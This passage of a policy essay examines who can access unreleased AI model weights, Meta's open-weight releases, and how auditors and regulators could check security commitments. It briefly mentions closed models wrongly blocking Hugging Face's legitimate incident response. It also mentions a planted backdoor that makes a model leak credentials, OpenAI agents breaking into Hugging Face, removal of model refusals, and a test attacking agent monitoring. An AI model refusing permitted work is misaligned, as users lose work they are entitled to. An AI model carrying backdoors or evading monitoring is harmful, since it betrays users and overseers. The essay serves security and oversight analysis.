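To justify the wait, the harm would therefore have to be more than 19 times as large as the benefit of two months' earlier access. That is plausible for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but not for a small translation model. The 5 percent chance of cancelling is an assumption. If a developer would publish the weights regardless of what it found, the chance is zero and the wait achieves nothing.

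Some versions will never be published. Mistral gives selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, a specialized variant of Large 4. If that variant is better at hacking than the public model, it still needs protection. There is less reason to protect a helpful-only version with the same abilities as the published model, because people can make their own by removing the published model's refusals. A thief would gain little from stealing it unless the developer had removed dangerous knowledge from the public version.

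Commercial timing gives a company a good reason to delay publishing weights, but the delay does little for the public. The developer can be the only one offering the model until competitors get the weights, as Mistral was during its preview of about three weeks. It may also keep some exclusive rights afterwards. Mistral's license lets people retrain Large 4 and use it commercially, but they need a separate license to offer it as a service to others.

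Access controls also protect the weights from tampering, which still matters a great deal on the last day before publication, when it no longer matters much who can read the final weights. An employee who can change them could plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. Everyone who downloaded the model would then have the altered version, and the developer couldn't repair their copies. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the model encountered its trigger in a coding tool, it handed over the project's credentials.

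An open release reveals little about whether the developer took any of these precautions. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, but METR's December 2025 list of companies with published frontier safety policies did not include Moonshot or any other Chinese developer. Outsiders therefore have little way to tell how many people could copy the Kimi weights before publication.

### Meta's releases since 2023

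Meta first tried a compromise between publishing its weights and keeping them private. In February 2023, it released the weights of LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case. The next month, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* recounts. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness.

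Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". LLaMA was still fairly closed to the public, but anyone malicious who looked for it could get it. His criticism is fair, because vetting researchers does little to control what they do with a copy. If Meta had sent the model to 500 people, each with a half-percent chance of passing it on, a leak would have been about 92 percent likely. Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers use them there, although this would have cost more and limited their research.

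After the leak, Meta published weights more widely, openly releasing successive Llama models up to Llama 4 in April 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). But in a 2024 submission to NTIA, Meta wrote that it decided case by case whether to publish a model, and that publishing might not make business sense given the cost of training. It had given only a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, a sound-generating model, because people might use it to impersonate voices. It had also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity.

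Zuckerberg sounded more cautious in July 2025. Meta would still open some of its work, but he seemed to be preparing to make its most advanced systems less open, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. At first, it was available only in Meta's own products and, for selected partners, through a private API preview. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, pointed out that this made it even less open than the models Meta's rivals sold. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

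Meta resumed open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it had trained on Muse Spark's outputs. Publishing Glimmer did not expose Muse Spark's weights. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* that Meta may have returned to open releases partly to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

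On October 15, Meta published a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). Three days earlier, it had announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it claimed rivaled the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude (Khaleej Times, *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition*, 2026). Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (TechCentral.ie, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta's policy is therefore close to that of OpenAI and Google, which also publish some models but keep their best ones private.

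Meta made Muse Spark Open by giving Muse Spark 1.2, the model it had been selling, further safety training for use outside Meta's services, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). The original 1.2 weights are therefore still unreleased, and the job-function rule could still apply to them.

This release also raises a safety problem that Meta avoided in April. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the company reduced the first Muse Spark's high risk in chemistry and biology partly by monitoring use. Meta can't monitor use when a model runs on other people's computers. Version 1.2 may have had a different risk rating, but it came from the same line of models.

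Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta said Muse Spark Open passed its release criteria, and that Meta added the safety training because people can modify open models. This training helps only if it survives deliberate attempts to remove it. The release criteria should therefore include retraining the model on dangerous examples, a test Meta skipped for the first Muse Spark because customers wouldn't have the weights.

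Running such a modified model doesn't require a data center. Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,024 combined. Users have to run a compressed version, because the weights take up 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter but 1,632 at two. The computers are expensive, but a small company or a determined individual could buy them.

Zuckerberg promised in August that Meta's independent board would be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This oversight would be most valuable for open releases, because Meta cannot undo a mistaken approval once it publishes the weights. The board would therefore need to finish its review before publication.

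### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. In a letter that CBS News quotes in part, they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models improve defense, make AI more transparent and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it.

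The companies are right that outsiders can examine an open model more thoroughly. They can read its internal numbers, repeat one another's experiments and continue their work even if the developer dislikes the results. But they often can't see the training data, because many developers publish only the weights.

Finding a flaw is less useful if nobody can make people fix it. In its submission to NTIA, Meta compared open models with open-source software, where public scrutiny has helped people find and repair vulnerabilities. The comparison works for flaws that harm the user. A company has good reason to replace a model that leaks its passwords, just as it would install a software update. Amodei's position is stronger for flaws that help users harm others, because someone who wants help making a nerve agent has no reason to replace a model whose refusals are easy to remove.

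The best recent evidence that open weights help defenders comes from the attack on Hugging Face. When the company investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken in, closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked some of the work because their safeguards misclassified it as an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Developers of closed models could give trusted defenders a less restricted version, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

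Zuckerberg has made a broader version of this argument, writing that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since a defender can use more computing power to search its own software for flaws. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than asking a model a question.

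Open weights also reduce the power of the companies that sell AI. Customers lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. A business that had downloaded an open model could have kept working. But open licenses can have conditions. Meta's terms for several recent Llama models, for example, don't license the versions that process images to companies based in the EU.

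Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic makes money by selling access to closed models, and NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* points out that Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can give models away without losing its main source of income. According to a headline on the same page, Anthropic opposes banning open models but supports safety testing for all models. The two sides may therefore disagree less about banning open models than about what developers should have to show before they publish.

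Meta also argued in 2024 that closed models create "an illusion of security", because they can leak and outsiders would then know little about how to limit the harm. This is a good reason for closed developers to prepare for theft and share information with defenders, but not to publish a dangerous model, because a leak might never happen and publication makes the weights available for certain.

A 2024 report by the US government's NTIA considered these arguments and compared three approaches: restricting open weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. One of its objections to restriction was that the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing similar models. That objection is stronger now that Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. The report is otherwise a poor guide to current risks, because the open models it discussed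 were much weaker than today's.

### Safeguards that pass to the user

An organization that runs an open model has to do much of the safety work that the developer of a closed model would do for its customers. Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance on this in October 2026, covering 30 types of risk. According to Help Net Security's summary, developers of closed models often provide filters and security monitoring, while open models often come as files without these protections.

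A hospital that downloads an open model to summarize patient records first has to make sure that no one altered the file before passing it on. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a cryptographic signature, which shows whether the file matches the one the developer published. Testing the model's behavior can't replace this check, because a backdoored model may behave normally until its input contains the trigger. However, the signature would still match if an insider had added the backdoor before the developer signed the file.

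The hospital then has to provide its own filters, usage limits and human oversight. If it compresses the model to run on cheaper machines, it should repeat its safety tests, because compression can weaken the model's built-in protections without making its summaries noticeably worse. It also has to monitor and respond to newly reported flaws. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend controls that can be updated quickly, such as filters, because retrained weights may arrive too late.

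If a hospital fine-tunes a published model on its own records, the resulting weights may contain private information. The hospital then has unreleased weights of its own and must decide which staff can copy them, even though anyone can download the original model.

This guidance helps organizations that want to run a model safely, but it doesn't stop people who want to remove the safeguards. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but that figure applies to the model as published, and someone planning an attack can first retrain it to remove its safeguards.

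### What restriction buys

Keeping weights private is less valuable if people can soon download an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months.

A four-month lead can still help defend against cyberattacks. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can give defenders early access so they can repair many of those flaws before attackers can download an equally good model. The lead is much less useful against biological threats, because governments can't stockpile vaccines and protective equipment that quickly.

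The delay is also longer for a model that hasn't launched. Suppose a thief steals a checkpoint three months before launch, and an open model matches the finished version four months after launch. If the checkpoint is already nearly as capable as the finished version, the thief has its abilities about seven months before the public can download a comparable model. A company that keeps its best model for internal use may have an even longer lead over open models, which comparisons of public models can't measure.

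An average lag also hides differences between tasks. Moonshot says Kimi K3 did better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, so the lag may be zero for that task. It could be shorter or longer than four months for dangerous abilities, which matter most in deciding whether to restrict a model. A general capability score also doesn't show how easily someone can remove a model's refusals or how much the model costs to run.

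The figure also doesn't show what would happen if closed developers started publishing everything. Open models would then have no lag, and nobody would have four months to prepare. It also doesn't show why open models catch up so quickly. Some learn from closed models' outputs, as Glimmer did from Muse Spark, and Zuckerberg wants US policy to protect that kind of learning. To the extent that open developers depend on it, a company could keep its weights perfectly secure and still lose much of its lead because others can query its models.

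## Checking whether a commitment has been kept

Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer keeps unreleased weights away from unauthorized employees, because the developer controls most of the evidence. An open release is easier to confirm, since anyone can download the files.

### Five kinds of evidence

A company's promise is the weakest evidence that it has kept its commitment. Meta's 2023 promise to limit weight access by job function shows what the company intended, or at least was willing to say. It gives outsiders something to check, but Meta could have made the same promise without changing anyone's access.

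A developer's own report is better evidence because it describes what the company has done, but the company also decides what counts as success. Meta, for example, claimed to have kept its 2023 commitment on sharing safety information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) disagreed. They credited that material under a separate commitment on public reporting. For the sharing commitment, they counted only information that companies shared beyond what they had published.

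An engineer who can open weights she has never needed can show that a company has broken its rule limiting access by job function, but colleagues without access can't show that the company has kept the rule, because they don't see the full list of who has access. Employees also have to feel free to speak. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute regularly grades AI companies, Meta's whistleblowing policy is of reasonable quality, but Meta has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Silence from Meta's staff is therefore weak evidence that the company is keeping its commitments.

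An independent auditor can compare every permission with every employee's current job, provided that the company lets her see both.

The hardest evidence to fake comes from outsiders who try to get the weights, or a decoy stored in the same way, because a restriction that exists only on paper won't stop them. Some tests of this kind already happen. In *AI #192*, the commentator thezvi reports that testers reached Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' software. He also lists a test in which METR attacked OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and comments that there is "more work left to do". Neither item shows whether anyone could have copied weights. A test also covers only the routes that the testers tried, while an audit can cover every account, so a company needs both to convince outsiders.

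### What the evidence would have to show

Five figures would give an outsider most of what she needs to check whether a developer is following the job-function rule. The table shows how the developer could report each figure, how an auditor could check it, and how testers could catch a mistake.

| Measure | Developer's report | Auditor's check | Outsiders' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with weight access | The number now and the highest number that year | Compare permissions on every storage system with the list of approved people | Try to read a decoy checkpoint from an ordinary employee's account |
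| Share with standing access | The percentage whose permission has no end date | List every permission without an end date | Try an account whose access should have expired |
| Time to remove access | The typical and longest delay after someone leaves or changes role | Compare personnel records with account records | Try a former employee's account the next day |
| Copies accounted for | The share of copies found in searches that were already on the inventory | Search the storage systems independently | Hide an unregistered decoy and time how long the company takes to find it |
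| Exceptions granted | How many, how long they lasted and the types of reason | Read a sample and check that the access ended | Request emergency access with a poor excuse |

A promise could include the same figures. For instance, Meta could promise that no more than 50 people will have access to the weights and that it will remove people's access within a day of their leaving. Employees could confirm the parts that affect them, such as how long they kept access after changing teams.

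The first figure is easy to manipulate. If fifty engineers share one program's account, the permission list shows a single holder. An auditor should count everyone who can use such an account, including anyone who can change what the program does.

An auditor who can check only some of the accounts needs a large sample. If 1 percent of accounts wrongly have access and she checks *n* at random, her chance of finding no violations is 0.99ⁿ. That is 82 percent for 20 accounts and 5 percent for about 300. A program with access to the permission system could check every account in minutes, so a company that offers only a sample should explain why.

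Counting copies is harder because nobody has a list of the forgotten ones. The auditor can borrow a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the company's inventory lists 190 copies of the weights. The auditor makes her own search and finds 40 copies, of which 38 are on the inventory. If the inventory includes the same share of all copies as it does of hers, the total is about:

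190 × 40 ÷ 38 = 200

About ten copies are therefore missing from the inventory, although she found only two of them. The real number is probably higher, because both searches are likely to miss a copy on an engineer's old test server.

To check whether each person's job requires the weights, the auditor would have to read a sample of the approved reasons and judge whether a weaker kind of access would have been enough, because even good figures wouldn't show this.

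### Attempts to score companies

In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments about their progress, and six answered. Wang and colleagues later checked the commitments more thoroughly than anyone had before. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by then.

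The researchers used only what each company had published about itself by December 31, 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores per person. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Many of the disagreements arose because the commitments were vaguely worded.

Three indicators concern model weights. The table shows the results for the six highest-scoring companies overall.

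| Company | Secure environment for weights | Insider threat detection program | Access limited to relevant staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |

Meta scored zero out of three on weights but 20 out of 30 overall, tied with Amazon and behind only four companies. Anthropic got no point for limiting access, although its 2024 security plan described time-limited access. The plan may not have counted because it only described what the company intended to do.

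Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at either 17 or 23 percent. The two averages differ because Wang and colleagues give Palantir, a data analysis company, zero in their text but full marks in their charts. The lower average fits their statement elsewhere in the text that no company got full marks.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, which is different from finding that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Suppose that 60 percent of companies that keep the job-function rule publish nothing useful about it, compared with 80 percent of those that break it. Someone who began with even odds that Meta kept the rule, and then learned that it had published nothing useful, should put the chance at:

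0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 43 percent

The percentages are invented, but the shift will be small whenever companies that keep the rule also often disclose nothing. Meta's zero should therefore make people only slightly more suspicious of its access controls, and is better evidence that Meta disclosed less than it could have. At least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so Wang and colleagues infer that others could disclose more without weakening their security.

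Meta would probably score higher today. The security measures it described in April 2026 might earn it the point for a secure environment, but probably not the one for limiting access, because it didn't say that access depended on a person's job. A company can raise this kind of score by publishing a description of its security measures, even if nobody's permissions change.

For the Future of Life Institute's latest index, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. Companies could also answer a survey, and Meta did. Meta received a D+ overall, up from a D in the previous edition, and rose from sixth place to fourth. Its safety framework received a C-.

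None of the index's 37 indicators is specifically about weight security. The panel may have considered weight security when grading how companies treat risks, but readers can't isolate its effect on a grade or tell from Meta's C- who can copy the company's weights. The institute's recommendations are more useful for checking commitments. It wants Meta to make its risk thresholds measurable and establish a way to audit its framework.

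### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

Broad scores can't show whether a company met a particular standard. A public argument about Anthropic in late 2025 came closer to doing so. Under the ASL-3 standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic aimed to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, but it excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with access to systems that process the weights, from that aim. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was falling short of the policy.

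He began with the fact that Anthropic's model Claude runs in many ordinary data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, the company's staff could walk up to the machines, alter the access logs or redirect a new copy to a different server. Someone with unlimited physical access to a running server can usually read its memory, and most of the protections that would prevent this aren't standard in data centers. A corporate espionage team at any of the three companies could therefore take the weights, and Anthropic had said it would stop such teams.

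Anthropic had also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Habryka thought this exception didn't apply, because the cloud companies wouldn't need new methods of attack. He didn't consider Anthropic's conduct especially reckless. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments without exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Habryka then asked whether this meant that no cloud provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the May 2025 policy change, which had excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Another Anthropic employee wrote that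 Habryka's scenario was out of scope, and doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners or that their executives would approve a theft.

The employee and Habryka then argued over who counted as an "insider". The employee cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency that seemed to cover anyone with authorized access, whoever employed them. Habryka objected that, under that definition, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a competitor's chief executive without breaking its policy.

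Habryka and the employee also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka had expected 50 to 100, but thought Anthropic's reading implied 2,000 to 3,000. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. That doesn't answer Habryka's point, because the policy referred to access to *systems that process* weights, and a technician can have access to a server without permission to read what is on it.

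Habryka has the better case on the wording, because Anthropic had listed "internal employees" among the attackers, divided insiders into two types, and dealt with partners' environments in a separate passage. The employee has a good reply, which is that ASL-3 was mainly meant to keep the model from individuals or small groups of terrorists, and a theft by a large cloud company wouldn't put it in their hands. Such a theft would still harm Anthropic, and the cloud company might protect the weights less well.

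Anthropic could settle what the policy meant by publishing an internal document, written before the dispute, that shows which people it had excluded and roughly how many. If cloud staff were on the list, that would confirm the company read its policy as excluding them. The employee also promised to push for clearer wording in the next version, but the 2026 rewrite left out the definition.

An independent auditor could check whether cloud staff are able to take Claude's weights. For each data center that holds them, the auditor could record who can reach the machines, who holds the encryption keys, and whether the hardware keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs. Skilled testers with a cloud administrator's powers and physical access to a server could then try to extract a decoy model. If they failed, Anthropic would have good evidence that it met the standard on either reading; otherwise,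 it could claim compliance only on its own reading. The auditor could publish the result without naming the cloud partner or describing the method.

### What the law requires and who checks

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must follow their published plans for securing unreleased weights and must not make materially false statements about whether they do. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

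The law requires no independent audit, and the developer may remove sensitive details from what it publishes if it explains in general terms what it removed and why. The attorney general is therefore most likely to learn of a broken access rule from an employee. The law protects certain employees who report serious risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel inside the company.

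Under California's incident reporting rules, unauthorized access to the weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a stolen copy before anyone had used it might not have to report the theft under that provision, although a warning would help most at that point.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits, but only from 2028. The audits will help check the job-function rule only if auditors can see actual permissions as well as written policies.

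In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The security appendix to the Code of Practice asks signatories to keep a register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, authorize only the people and software that need access, and review these permissions at least every six months. It also asks them to limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, carry out background checks, and arrange independent security reviews. Signatories may use other methods that achieve the same aims. A company that followed the appendix would already have most of the information for the first and fourth rows of the earlier table of measures.

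The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. The AI Act still applies to any model of this kind that Meta offers in the EU, but Meta can choose another way to show that its security is adequate.

The European Commission checks compliance through its AI Office. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also made information requests that month. The Commission could use such a request to ask for all five figures on weight access, but the answers would go to officials, and the public might learn only that the Commission had asked.

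Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which Meta signed, companies are due to hire outside auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls have to be in place. The auditors may therefore have to start without a common standard to audit against. The companies could easily add weight access to the minimum standards while they are still writing them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing such a model. An approval system that examined only the model's behavior would not show who could copy its weights in the months before the developer applied.

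Embedded evaluators could directly observe the period before a model's release. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has announced that it is allowing "at least some form" of them. To check access to the weights, they would need permission lists and logs, which an evaluator who came to study the model might never ask for.

### Secrecy and accountability

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. A list of exceptions, for example, would show where the controls are weakest. But a company can use the same argument to hide the fact that it has never enforced a rule.

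In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a compromise in which a developer would write a report whenever it begins internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model, arguing that this use is safe. The same format would serve the laws in California and New York and the EU's code. Insider-threat indicators would go mainly to regulators in confidence rather than into a public summary. Having the report when internal use begins is as useful as the confidentiality. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and a report written for the launch would have come too late to affect how the company protected the model before then.

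A regulator could also interpret incidents better than an outsider. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, OpenAI discovered an alleged spy in October 2026, and the FBI arrested the person. To an outsider, this could mean either that OpenAI is good at detecting spies or that spies can get in easily. A regulator who knew what the person could access and how long OpenAI took to notice could judge which was closer to the truth.

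Confidential reporting has two weaknesses. The public has to trust the regulator to read the reports and act on them, which requires staff who understand both security and AI. The regulator's files would also be a target for theft, since they would describe the insider risks at several developers.

It is probably best to divide the evidence by how much it would help an attacker. The number of people with access would help very little, especially if the company published it three months late and in broad bands such as "under 25" or "25 to 100". The same is true of the share with standing access and the typical time to remove access. A large number of unregistered copies is more sensitive, because a thief would learn from it that searching for one is worthwhile. The company could report that figure to the regulator first and publish it after dealing with the copies. Names, locations and the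 reasons for individual exceptions should stay with the regulator or auditor.

The regulator could then publish the date it last checked a developer's figures and whether they were accurate. This would give an attacker almost no useful information, but it would make the developer's own report more like an audit.

### A checklist applied to Meta

The checklist below applies these tests to Meta's 2023 promise, version 2 of its framework and its April 2026 report on Muse Spark.

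| Question | Meta's public record | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a rule on who may hold the weights? | The 2023 promise; version 2 refers to access controls but doesn't repeat the job-function rule | Partly |
| Does the rule clearly cover the company's leading model? | The definition of a covered model may exclude Muse Spark | No |
| How many people have weight access? | No figure | No |
| How many of them have standing access? | No figure | No |
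| How quickly does access end? | No figure | No |
| Does the company track every copy? | A central inventory and a process for finding unregistered copies, without results | Partly |
| How many exceptions has it granted? | No figure | No |
| Can staff safely report a breach? | Meta is developing a reporting channel, but the Future of Life Institute criticizes its treatment of dissent | Partly |
| Has an independent auditor checked access? | Neither document describes such an audit; the accord requires Meta to hire an outside auditor | Not shown |
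| Have outsiders tried to get the weights? | Outsiders tested the model's behavior; the report describes no outside test of weight security | Not shown |

A reader can't tell from these answers whether Meta has kept the promise it made more than three years ago. The RAND framework for SL3 would give an auditor a ready-made set of controls to check.

Meta could answer several of these questions with little effort. A company with a complete inventory and working access controls can produce the five figures from its own systems. Meta has promised to include relevant incidents from pre-release use in its reports on future frontier models, and it could include the figures in those reports too.

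Testing would take more work, but Meta already uses outside testers. Apollo Research tested Muse Spark before its release, and another outside team tried to get past the model's safeguards. Before launch, Meta fixed most of the weaknesses that team found. Meta could hire security testers on similar terms, give them an ordinary employee's account and a decoy checkpoint to look for, and publish whether they got it.
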